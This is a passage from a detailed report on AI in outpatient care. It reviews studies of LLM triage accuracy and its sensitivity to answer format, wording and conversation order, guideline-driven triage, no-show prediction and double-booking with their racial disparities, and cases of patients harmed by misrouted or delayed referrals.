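Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't let ChatGPT Health ask questions, and they made it reduce its advice to a single letter. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that these rules produced much of the measured failure. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they tested newer general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model one version of each of the original 60 vignettes and varied the wording and the answer format.

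| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, under the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format barely affects overall accuracy but can triple the rate of missed emergencies. The answers behind the 50% in the third row suggest that it doesn't replicate the original finding, although the figure looks similar. The models typically told the patient with ketoacidosis to check her glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or she couldn't measure them. The scale has no letter for "today", so the models that scored the answers put this advice under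 "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers thought the advice in the two from these cases was appropriate and safe.

An earlier experiment by the same team seemed to show that free text was better. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in all 25 of their free-text answers, but chose the letter for emergency care at most 6 times in 25. The team first concluded that natural conversation restores performance, but withdrew that claim after the larger experiment suggested the opposite. They also changed "not model capability" in the paper's title to "not only model capability".

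The reply shows that 52% isn't a stable property of these models. ChatGPT Health itself had missed only one of the four emergencies on the version of each vignette that both teams used. But the reply doesn't show that the advice was good enough. In every format, most of the models wrongly triaged the asthma patient without test results, although the reviewing physician doubted that the case needed an emergency department at all. An answer with three conditions also leaves the patient to finish the triage herself.

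Requiring a model to answer with a single letter resembles outpatient practice, because even if a hospital lets a chatbot write freely, the booking software eventually needs a single value, such as routine or urgent. These results suggest that the same model, given the same symptoms, can put a patient in a different queue depending on how the software prompts it for that value. A hospital should therefore test the model with the exact format it will use.

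In a follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked inside smaller models to find where the question format has its effect. They ran the same vignettes through two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, whose internal workings are open to inspection. They could tell almost perfectly whether a case was an emergency from each model's internal activity while it processed the symptoms, whichever format the question used. That signal was weaker when the model was about to produce its answer letter, and activity related to the multiple-choice instructions dominated. Multiple choice lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smaller Gemma and raised it by 10 in the larger one. At least in these small models, the information seems to be present but to get lost before the model answers.

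### Good at ranking, bad at drawing the line

Software that predicts urgency often gives each patient a score, and researchers usually summarise the quality of the scores with the area under the curve (AUC). For every possible cut-off score, the curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-urgent patients whom the software wrongly flags. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen urgent patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

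In a systematic review, Ashour (2026) pooled four studies of adults in emergency departments and found an AUC of 0.874 for AI that predicts critical illness or deterioration. The studies varied a great deal, and a new hospital could expect an AUC anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.92. In four studies that compared AI directly with an alternative, the AI's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher. These results come from emergency departments, where serious illness is much more common than in most outpatient clinics.

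An AUC of 0.874 still doesn't tell a hospital how many urgent patients it will miss. Take the imaginary clinic with 50 urgent patients among 1,000, and assume that the scores of urgent and non-urgent patients form two bell curves of equal width. Software with this AUC could then perform in any of these ways:

| Cut-off | Urgent patients caught | Urgent patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
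| Strict | 22 | 28 | 38 |
| Medium | 39 | 11 | 190 |
| Loose | 46 | 4 | 380 |

The AUC is the same in every row because the software is the same. Two different programs can also have the same AUC and behave quite differently. For example, a program might rank 44 of the 50 urgent patients above everybody else and the other six at the very bottom, perhaps because they have a disease that was missing from its training records. Its AUC would be 0.88. It could catch the 44 without any false alarms, but a cut-off low enough to catch any of the other six would also flag every non-urgent patient.

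Ashour likewise notes that few published studies report how their software performs at a working cut-off. The review projects that AI could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 emergency visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. Those figures come from a model with assumed cut-offs, and nobody has observed them in a hospital.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (July 2026), Yamin, Kelly and colleagues found that models could rank patients well by risk without making good decisions about their care. Using the ChatGPT Health vignettes, they asked GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 how likely each patient was to need emergency care and, separately, what the patient should do. The probabilities gave AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99, so even GPT-5 mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, was very good at telling which patients were sicker.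 Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, while the newer models caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

Yamin and colleagues attribute most of this difference to how probable an emergency must be before each model refers the patient. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing an emergency is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and the probability of an emergency is *p*, then referring the patient is better when *kp* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* > 1/(*k* + 1). The threshold is 50% for someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad and about 17% for someone who considers a missed emergency five times as bad. When nobody specifies *k*, the model's threshold still implies a value for it, and the researchers found that this value varied widely between models and even between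 settings of the same model.

They then put the ratio into the instructions. When they told GPT-5 mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Larger models mostly followed the requested ratio, the Claude models moved in the right direction but not as far, and small models without step-by-step reasoning hardly responded. Any hospital could try this simple fix if it is willing to state how many unnecessary referrals it would accept to avoid one missed emergency.

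These results are only partly reassuring. The 94% to 100% comes from the same four emergency vignettes about the same two illnesses. When the researchers used a wider set, which included stroke and meningitis but also borderline cases, the AUCs fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. They also couldn't reproduce the deployed service, whose instructions OpenAI hasn't published. GPT-5 mini's probabilities suggest that it should have caught more emergencies than the service did, even with the same number of false alarms. The newer models' caution would also cause many false alarms in an outpatient clinic. At a false-alarm rate of 12% to 28%, they would wrongly flag 114 to 266 of the imaginary clinic's 950 non-urgent patients to find about 50 urgent ones.

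### When members of the public do the typing

In the ChatGPT Health tests, researchers supplied the patient's messages. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had members of the public do this instead. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. Each participant worked through medical scenarios from a set of ten, and had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or wait.

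| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with an LLM did no better than the control group. The models nearly always recognised the illness but chose the right level of care only slightly more than half the time (first row), which is a warning for triage. Most of the models' medical knowledge never reached the participants' answers (second row).

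The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, according to Nature Asia (2026). The models also sometimes gave misleading or wrong replies. A model that receives the whole scenario has the decisive detail, but a person who has read the same scenario may type only two of five symptoms because she doesn't know which ones matter.

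Bean and colleagues also found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. This is a reason to trust the department results less too, because physicians wrote the cases for GPT-4o and an LLM played the patients for PIORS. The three models Bean and colleagues tested are now old, and a hospital chatbot that asks a fixed set of questions might recover some of what people leave out, but developers would have to test it with real people to find out.

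### Holding on to the first complaint

Even when the patient mentions the important fact, the model may give it too little weight if it comes late. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between emergency department nurses and patients. They stopped each conversation at five points and asked the model for an urgency level from 1 to 5. Most of the conversations were simulated from real hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

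The researchers measured agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give, and large misses lower the score more than small ones. Given a completed record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and their scores generally didn't improve as the conversations went on. Scores after the whole conversation were about the same as after the first four turns, which cover little more than the reason for the visit.

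To find out why, Srirag and colleagues deleted different parts of the conversations. Deleting the opening turns changed the models' performance at every later point, but deleting stretches from the middle made almost no difference, even though those turns contained vital signs and medical history. The models could find the danger signs in the later turns when the researchers asked for them directly, but didn't use them properly. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on.

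Three clinicians read 50 of the same conversations and could choose when to commit to a level. They tended to wait for later turns and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30. Asking the models to reason at length, plan first or take a majority vote over several attempts didn't remove the problem.

These were emergency patients, but the pattern is worrying for anyone whose first complaint sounds ordinary. The woman in the earlier example would start with "headache" and might not mention her scalp until six questions later, when the model may already have classed her case as routine. Because the models did much better on completed records, a hospital could try having the software finish and tidy the history before it rates the urgency.

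### Changing the answer when only the wording changes

A model can also give too much weight to details that don't matter. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote nearly 2,000 medical cases while trying to keep the medical content the same. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, after excluding cases where it was relevant. In some cases they made the patient sound more emotional and colloquial, or more hesitant. Five models and ten physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral.

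On the original wording, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the average individual physician. When the patient's language was made more colourful, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16 for Qwen2.5-32B. Most of the models already recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and the rewording often made this worse. A patient who writes dramatically might therefore get an appointment that a patient who writes flatly needs more.

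Rewriting a case might accidentally change its medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed. This check slightly favors the physicians because it removes the cases on which they changed their minds. The models are also at least a generation old, and GPT-4o wrote the emotional versions, so real patients' outbursts may have a different effect.

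In a more recent test of ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or gender on its recommendations. In borderline cases, however, the remark designed to influence its recommendations raised the share that shifted from 3.3% to 13.3%. Including test results also affected its response to a patient who described thoughts of suicide and had a method in mind. The service displayed its crisis notice all 16 times when the message contained no test results, but never when they were included.

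### Making the model follow the nurses' guidelines

One remedy is to stop asking the model for an overall judgement. In ALLMTS, the telephone triage system described earlier, Janiszewski and colleagues have the LLM follow nurses' written guidelines (314 for adults). The software shortlists the guidelines that best match the intake note, and the model picks one. The guideline contains specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is vomiting blood or material that looks like coffee grounds, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. Ordinary code, not the model, then turns the most urgent "yes" into a level of care. Some questions lead to a different guideline, where the process starts again.

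The researchers compared this with simpler uses of the same model, GPT-5.2, on 566 written intake notes with 14 possible outcomes.

| Method | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model reads the chosen guideline and decides | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| ALLMTS answers the guideline's questions | 95% | 4% | 2% |

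Most of the improvement comes from giving the model the right guideline to read. Answering the questions one by one adds another five percentage points and makes the results more consistent. When the researchers ran 50 of the notes ten times each, using broader urgency levels, ALLMTS was right all ten times on 47, compared with 28 for the model alone. On those 50 notes, five expert nurses chose the correct outcome 94.4% of the time, while ALLMTS scored 98% in its main run.

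This approach should help with both of the errors described above, although the researchers didn't test for either. A list of yes-or-no questions makes the model check for each danger sign, even one that appears late in the note, and the patient's tone should have little effect on the answer to a question about vomiting blood. The first complaint could still mislead the model earlier, when it chooses a guideline, because that choice depends largely on the first complaint.

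The 95% should be heavily discounted because the company that owns the guidelines also wrote the test notes, designing each one to trigger a particular question in a particular guideline. The researchers acknowledge that this is circular. On two outside collections of cases, ALLMTS was right only 41% and 58% of the time. More than half of its errors on the first collection were cases where it found no "yes" and gave no answer. On the second, most errors were definite answers at the wrong level.

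Clinical experts who reviewed those outside cases thought they contained too little detail to apply the guidelines, and that a nurse would have needed to ask the caller questions. ALLMTS can't ask questions, and it treats any symptom the note doesn't mention as absent. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can record a symptom as "unknown" and then either question the caller or pass the case to a nurse.

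## How does AI fill appointment slots, and who ends up waiting?

Once a patient's department and urgency are decided, scheduling software assigns a slot based mostly on attendance records and clinic timetables, not symptoms. It is designed to keep staff busy without making patients wait too long, which is difficult because some patients don't turn up. *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*, a review of controlled trials by Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, gives an average no-show rate of about 23% worldwide. England's rate is much lower, at about 5.5% on the figures given earlier.

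### From forecast to timetable

A full scheduling system first uses past registrations to forecast how many patients each department will see on, say, a Monday morning in January. Managers plan staffing around the forecast.

It then estimates how likely each booked patient is to miss the appointment. *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) predicted no-shows for MRI scans at the University Hospital of Zurich from 14 facts about the patient and the appointment, including age, marital status, distance from the hospital and how far ahead the patient had booked. The patient's record of missed appointments was one of the strongest predictors.

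Next, the software sets the length of each slot and decides where to book two patients at once. Oikonomidi and colleagues reviewed a trial in which an Italian MRI clinic used each patient's no-show risk and expected scan length to estimate how many minutes no-shows would waste that day. Ten half-hour scans with a 10% risk each, for example, would waste 30 minutes on average. Once the estimate reached the length of one scan, the clinic double-booked the appointment with the highest no-show risk.

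Requests and cancellations keep arriving after that, so some newer systems decide case by case. Amalina and An (2026), in *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program that gives each patient who requests an appointment her own slot, puts her in a shared slot or rejects the request. They train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the results. On the day of the appointment, other software can reorder the queue or suggest moving staff when a department gets busy.

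### Whose time counts?

To compare two timetables, the software needs a single number for how bad each one is. The usual choice, as Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) explain in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, is a weighted sum:

cost = *a* × patients' waiting time + *b* × staff idle time + *c* × staff overtime

The software looks for the timetable with the lowest weighted total of three kinds of time. Somebody has to choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, which set how much a minute of each kind counts.

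Suppose a doctor has three 30-minute slots and four patients. Two of the patients have a 40% no-show risk and two have a 10% risk. Two patients must share a slot, and the clinic makes it the last one so that nobody else is delayed. If both come, one of them waits 30 minutes and the doctor finishes 30 minutes late. If neither comes, the doctor sits idle.

The probability that two patients both attend is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if each has a 40% risk of missing their appointment, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if each has a 10% risk.

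| Who shares the last slot | Chance that both attend | Expected waiting | Expected idle time | Expected overtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two 40% patients | 36% | 10.8 min | 10.8 min | 10.8 min |
| One of each | 54% | 16.2 min | 16.2 min | 16.2 min |
| The two 10% patients | 81% | 24.3 min | 24.3 min | 24.3 min |

(The three times in each row are equal because an average of exactly three patients attend for three slots.)

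The software therefore double-books the two high-risk patients. It would do so with any positive weights, because that timetable is best on all three measures. But a high-risk patient who turns up waits nine minutes on average, while a low-risk patient never waits.

The weights affect whether the clinic should double-book. With a fourth slot, each patient could have her own, and nobody would wait or work late, but the doctor would be idle for 30 minutes on average. If overtime has the same weight as idle time, double-booking is preferable only when a minute of a patient's time counts for less than about 78% of a minute of the doctor's. If overtime has one and a half times the weight, the threshold falls to about 28%. A clinic that sets *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 1 implicitly values one minute of the doctor's time as much as five minutes of a patient's.

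A weighted sum also doesn't reflect how waiting is divided among patients, so one patient who waits an hour adds as much to the total as six who wait ten minutes each. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024) describes an alternative that guarantees every patient a maximum wait. This would prevent the worst cases, but the same patients could still get the longest waits allowed.

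### When the risk follows race and income

Some groups of patients are more likely to miss appointments than others. *Predictors of No-Show in Neurology Clinics* analyses about 71,000 patients at one US institution, of whom 16% missed their appointments. The odds of a no-show were 47% higher for Black patients than for white patients. They were also 34% higher for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, than for patients with other insurance. Longer gaps between booking and appointment raised the odds too.

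*Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments*, from the University of Pennsylvania, reports a survey of 186 patients who had missed an appointment. The most common reason, given by 22%, was that they hadn't known about it. A no-show model would count the missed appointment against the patient, even though the hospital may have failed to tell her.

Samorani and colleagues studied what happens when scheduling software acts on such predictions. They used data from a large US specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher no-show rate than other patients. The data covered about 40,000 appointments, according to Jercich in *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*. When the researchers applied the leading scheduling method to these data, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients. This figure comes from one clinic, and it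 is relative, so the extra wait could be about three minutes if other patients wait ten, or fifteen if they wait fifty.

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022), a later article by an overlapping team, uses an example with five patients and four half-hour slots to explain how the gap arises. Three of the patients are Black and have a higher predicted no-show risk. The software puts two of them in the same slot and the third in the next, where her absence would let the doctor catch up. If all three come, one of the two sharing a slot has to wait, and so does the third. Of the other two patients, one never waits and the other waits only if all three Black patients attend. The software can produce this timetable without data on anyone's race.

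Shanklin and colleagues compare four corrections. In the table, "loss of efficiency" means how much worse a timetable made with the correction scores on the weighted sum than one made with the usual method.

| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | About 30% | None |
| Give every patient the same no-show risk | None | 14% |
| Predict without social and economic data | 10% | 4% |
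| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | No significant difference | 1% |

Removing data such as postcode and employment doesn't solve the problem because a patient's past no-shows also correlate with race. The last method works best because it keeps the accurate predictions and changes only what the software minimises. But it requires the hospital to use race in booking, which some will be reluctant to do. Samorani and colleagues write that the methods that don't use race fail to achieve both efficiency and fairness, while Shanklin and colleagues think the one aimed at the longest individual waits largely succeeds. A gap of 8% remains, so the first judgement seems closer to the truth.

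Some hospitals have avoided the problem by not overbooking. In a case study that Flagel (2026) summarises in *Prediction without intervention*, a US academic health system found that the no-show model in its records software used ethnicity, religion and financial class, among other data. The health system rejected overbooking as unfair and instead tried contacting patients at high risk of missing appointments. But researchers still propose overbooking. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes a no-show model for children's appointments that is meant to support "strategic double booking" and reduce costs. Amalina and An's program has three objectives: to use slots well, to avoid both patients in a double-booked slot turning up, and to keep expected attendance close to one patient per slot. All three favour pairing patients with a high no-show risk, and none concerns who those patients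 are. The model doesn't cover what happens inside the clinic, so it doesn't calculate waiting times.

Overbooking can also benefit the patients it inconveniences. In a US endoscopy trial reviewed by Oikonomidi and colleagues, researchers used predicted no-shows to offer other patients a "fast track" appointment. Those who accepted came within two weeks instead of waiting more than 30 days, but they had no fixed time and risked a long wait on the day. The odds of accepting were about twice as high for Black patients as for white patients. Clinics ran roughly half an hour longer on fast-track days. This seems much fairer than secretly double-booking people who have missed appointments, because fast-track patients chose to risk a wait and got an earlier examination in return.

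### Helping patients attend

Double booking fills the doctor's time but doesn't help patients who miss their appointments. Clinics can instead use the same predictions to offer these patients help. Oikonomidi and colleagues found eight controlled trials of interventions guided by models that predict no-shows, all in high-income countries.

| What the clinic did | Trials and appointments | No-shows with usual booking | No-shows with the intervention |
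|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text message | 1 trial, 158,669 | 11.4% | 10.2% to 10.6% |
| Telephone call | 3 trials, 4,959 | 22.6% | 11.1% to 16.9% |
| Calls from a patient navigator | 1 trial, 4,425 | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Overbooking | 3 trials, 31,766 | Not comparable | Very uncertain effect |

The navigator, a trained staff member at a cancer clinic, telephoned the riskiest 20% of patients seven days and one day before their appointments, answered their questions and helped with anything that might stop them from coming. The calls had a statistically significant effect for white and Black patients, but not for Hispanic patients, Asian patients or patients on Medicaid. Those groups may have been too small to show an effect, but a clinic can't assume that the calls help everyone equally.

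Fewer no-shows don't necessarily mean more patients seen. Oikonomidi and colleagues conclude that telephone calls probably don't increase attendance. A patient who says a week ahead that she can't come isn't counted as a no-show, but she still misses her care unless staff find her another date. The clinic still benefits because it has time to give her slot to someone else.

It is also unclear how much the prediction contributes. In earlier research, texting everyone a reminder cut the risk of a no-show by about 25% compared with no reminder. In the newer trial, an extra text to high-risk patients cut it by 9%, but many of the patients already received one reminder, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Oikonomidi and colleagues found no trial that tested targeted reminders against reminders for everybody. Better wording may sometimes be enough. Flagel reports a randomised test at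 14 Israeli hospitals that used no prediction, in which the no-show rate was 14.2% with the best of eight new text messages and 21.1% with the standard message.

The evidence on transport is mixed, and one trial combined it with telephone calls. At MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system that serves many people on low incomes, schedulers called a random selection of patients whose predicted no-show risk was at least 15%. They offered transport or a video appointment to patients who mentioned an obstacle, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023). No-shows were 33% among those assigned to receive a call and 36% among the others. Among Black patients, the rates were 36% and 42%, so the calls narrowed the racial gap. (The university's announcement gives a 36% reduction for Black patients, but the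 rates above, which Flagel reports, imply about 14%.) The trial can't separate the effect of transport from that of the call.

MetroHealth's result makes a strong case against double booking as the default. Double booking and extra support can both start from the same risk score, but Black patients waited longer with double booking and missed fewer appointments with support. Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, likewise want hospitals to use predictions to add support, not to restrict access. In their data from a joint-replacement clinic, the riskiest 20% of visits included about 60% of the no-shows, so a clinic could reach most patients who needed help without calling everyone.

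*Predictors of No-Show in Neurology Clinics* recommends flexible slots and video appointments for groups at high risk of missing appointments, but its data cover only who missed appointments and can't show whether either change would help. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* finds that, at a children's hospital in Toronto, family income is related to both no-shows and waits of more than an hour. *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times*, from the same hospital, tests models that predict both problems so that schedulers can offer families more suitable arrangements. Predicting long waits as well as absences is a sensible change, since most scheduling models treat the patient only as a possible cause of delay.

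### The Zurich trial

McMahon and colleagues ran a trial of their no-show model in routine work, and the model didn't help. They trained it on 38,141 MRI appointments from 2015 to 2021, of which 16.6% were no-shows. They counted cancellations with less than two days' notice as no-shows because staff could rarely refill those slots. The model had an AUC of 0.65 on appointments held back for testing. About four of the ten patients with the highest predicted risk each week were no-shows, compared with fewer than two in a random ten.

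The researchers then ran the model for 13 months without acting on its predictions, and the AUC fell to 0.61. The hospital's work had changed since the training years. Prostate scans had made up 2% to 3% of appointments in those years and were approaching 10% by the end of the trial. The most informative predictor had been a missing reason for the appointment, and staff now left the reason blank much less often.

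From March to December 2023, a scheduling coordinator telephoned high-risk patients three to five working days before their scans. In the call group, 21.9% of 274 patients were no-shows, compared with 22.0% of 460 in the control group. Chance could have shifted this difference by about six percentage points in either direction, so the trial makes a very large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a three-point benefit like MetroHealth's. The comparison was also only partly random, because every high-risk patient identified on a day without calls went into the control group.

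The coordinator reached 158 of the 274 patients and didn't try again if nobody answered. The no-show rate was 18.4% among patients who answered and 26.7% among those who didn't. People who answer calls from a hospital may be more likely to attend anyway, so this difference doesn't show that the conversation reduced no-shows.

The control group also shows that double-booking on these predictions would have been risky. The model had rated all these patients as at high risk of missing their appointments, yet 78% of them came without a call. If the hospital had booked two of them into the same slot, both would have turned up about 61% of the time.

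Trials without a control group tend to show much better results. Flagel describes a primary care network in the United Arab Emirates that reported a 50.7% fall in no-shows after coordinators began contacting high-risk patients. The researchers compared the periods before and after the change, so other changes could have contributed. Four of the eight researchers also had links to the vendor.

### A whole hospital in simulation

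Larger systems are designed to manage patient flow through every department. *Artificial intelligence in outpatient management* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies one for a Shenzhen hospital with about 3.2 million outpatient visits a year. The scheduling gains it reports come entirely from a computer simulation.

The forecasts did use real registration records, from 2023 and 2024. The researchers compared an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, with ARIMA, a standard statistical method. The LSTM was 90% accurate for mornings, 88% for afternoons and 85% for evenings, compared with 80%, 75% and 70% for ARIMA. However, the researchers split the records at random into training and test sets, so a model can learn from the days before and after the one it has to predict. In real use, the later days would not have happened yet.

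To test scheduling, the researchers simulated a hospital whose arrivals and consultation times resembled the real ones. The AI system monitored arrivals, planned appointments and staffing, and raised an alert when demand surged so that simulated managers could move staff or extend opening hours. The average wait across the hospital fell from 42 to 28 minutes. It fell from 45 to 30 minutes in internal medicine, from 50 to 35 in surgery and from 40 to 25 in paediatrics.

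Quan and colleagues ran no significance tests and acknowledge that the real hospital may behave differently. The program moves simulated staff as required, but a real surgeon can't always cover a paediatric clinic. The researchers report only departmental averages, so readers can't tell whether some patients waited longer under the new schedule. In a survey, 30 doctors estimated that the system let them see about 20% more patients a day. The doctors' basis for this estimate is unclear, because the researchers write that they couldn't test the system in the hospital's operations.

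### When a booking becomes a medical decision

A human scheduler can correct the software only if she can see what is wrong. The Zurich team built a prototype screen that lists the coming week's appointments in order of no-show risk and colours them blue, yellow or red for low, medium or high risk. Three schedulers tried it with invented data and gave it an average score of 7.5 out of 9. The screen doesn't show which patients would be harmed by missing their scan. The navigator at the cancer clinic had a more useful list, which included the reason for each appointment and any recent hospital stay, so she could have noticed if a patient at high risk of missing an appointment had just been discharged.

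Clinics also differ in how much they let staff decide. In a US dermatology trial reviewed by Oikonomidi and colleagues, the software suggested which appointments to overbook, and the clinic took each doctor's preferences into account. Staff reportedly liked having less to work out, though that could make them less likely to question a suggestion. Human decisions are not always fairer. *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments* notes that staff who book by telephone can often choose which times to offer, and that a caller's name or voice may signal race.

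Suppose the woman with the headache missed two appointments last year because her bus didn't come, and a model now gives her a 40% no-show risk. If the software double-books her rheumatology slot, she may wait an extra half hour. But if it rejects her request, or moves her to next week because a more reliable patient wants the slot, it has in effect treated her as less urgent. The 14 facts in the Zurich model don't include a rating of how soon the patient needs to be seen.

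Software that orders a waiting list could make the same mistake with thousands of patients. For example, a program might multiply each patient's urgency, on a scale of 1 to 10, by her chance of attending, to avoid wasting slots. A patient with an urgency of 10 and a 60% chance of attending scores 6. One with an urgency of 8 and a 90% chance scores 7.2 and goes first. The sicker patient then waits longer because of a factor the hospital may regard as administrative, and the delay could injure her.

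Flagel argues that a scheduling tool is likely to meet the legal definition of a medical device once its score feeds into a model of clinical risk. But a program can delay a sick patient's appointment even if its score never feeds into such a model. To prevent this, a clinician could set the latest safe date for each patient, and the software could choose only among earlier slots. The clerk also needs to see that date, because otherwise she has no reason to object when the program offers a convenient slot ten days later.

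## What happens to patients who are misrouted or delayed?

A routing error that delays an appointment by ten days usually does no harm, but it injures the few patients whose illness gets worse in that time, unless somebody notices the error first. The danger therefore depends a good deal on who could notice the error and how soon.

### From the error to the injury

Sometimes staff book an urgent patient as routine. *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* (2024), a report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes a patient with a history of skin cancer who used a GP practice's online form to report a new skin problem. A GP telephoned and made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate for the type of cancer suspected. The problem then got worse. The patient noticed at once and sent another form, which described signs of a more aggressive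 cancer but didn't mention the earlier one. Administrative staff assumed that the patient was already under follow-up and marked the request as routine. No clinician assessed the change until a GP saw the patient two weeks later. The GP made an urgent referral, and the patient needed complex surgery.

If a patient goes to the wrong specialty, often nobody notices until the doctor in that clinic sees her, and she may then have to queue again. HSSIB's interim report *Electronic patient record systems* (August 2026) examines the NHS scheme through which GPs ask specialists for advice. It found that specialists sometimes sent a case back and told the GP to try another specialty, which could require a new request. Some patients had no correct queue to join because, for example, the children's service took nobody over 16 and the adult service took nobody under 18.

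Requests can also sit unread. *Allan Hamilton* (Mutch, 2024), a coroner's report on preventing future deaths, describes a man who emailed his GP practice on 14 November 2023 to say that he was having difficulty breathing. The practice replied three days later to ask whether he still needed an appointment. He died of pneumonia and was found at home on 19 November. The coroner concluded that he would probably not have died when he did if a doctor had seen him on the 14th. The practice had no system for tracking such emails and no clear way to triage them.

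A referral may not even reach a list. *Richard Moss* (Heath, 2025) describes a 72-year-old whose GP meant to refer him to a rapid access chest pain clinic on 15 March 2024. The practice's software alerted colleagues to a completed referral only if the doctor selected that option by hand. Nobody had acted on the referral when the patient died of a heart attack more than ten weeks later, although the coroner couldn't say that acting on it would have saved him. Neither man could have known that nobody was working on his request, but staff could have found either request within a day if their software had shown every open request and its age.

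When a hospital rejects a referral, the GP can see this from the reply but may not be able to change the decision. HSSIB's 2026 report describes a GP who suspected skin cancer and sent several referrals, each returned with advice based on a photograph. More than six months passed before a specialist saw the patient and diagnosed a melanoma, which was by then more advanced. If the hospital loses the referral, the GP may not hear about it. In another case, a hospital accidentally cancelled a referral for a patient with blood in her urine and told neither her nor the GP. When she sought help again six months later, she had endometrial cancer that required major surgery.

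HSSIB's 2024 investigation found that some patients who couldn't manage the online form went without care, while others went to an emergency department or asked somebody else to fill it in. When a patient abandons a form halfway, staff have no request to follow up, so they are unlikely to notice her unless she gets worse and seeks help again.

### What delay costs

The harm from a delay depends on the disease, and researchers have measured it for only some diseases. In *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (2020), Hanna, King and colleagues pooled 34 observational studies covering about 1.27 million patients. Each four-week delay in surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death, depending on the cancer. If 20 in every 100 patients would die within five years after prompt surgery, an 8% higher risk per four weeks would mean about 21 deaths after a four-week delay and between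 24 and 25 after a twelve-week delay.

These figures are only a guide, because the studies measured the wait from diagnosis or an earlier treatment, while a routing error usually delays the diagnosis itself. The figures could also understate the harm of delay, because doctors may operate sooner on the patients who look sickest, or overstate it, because frail patients may wait longer when they need more preparation.

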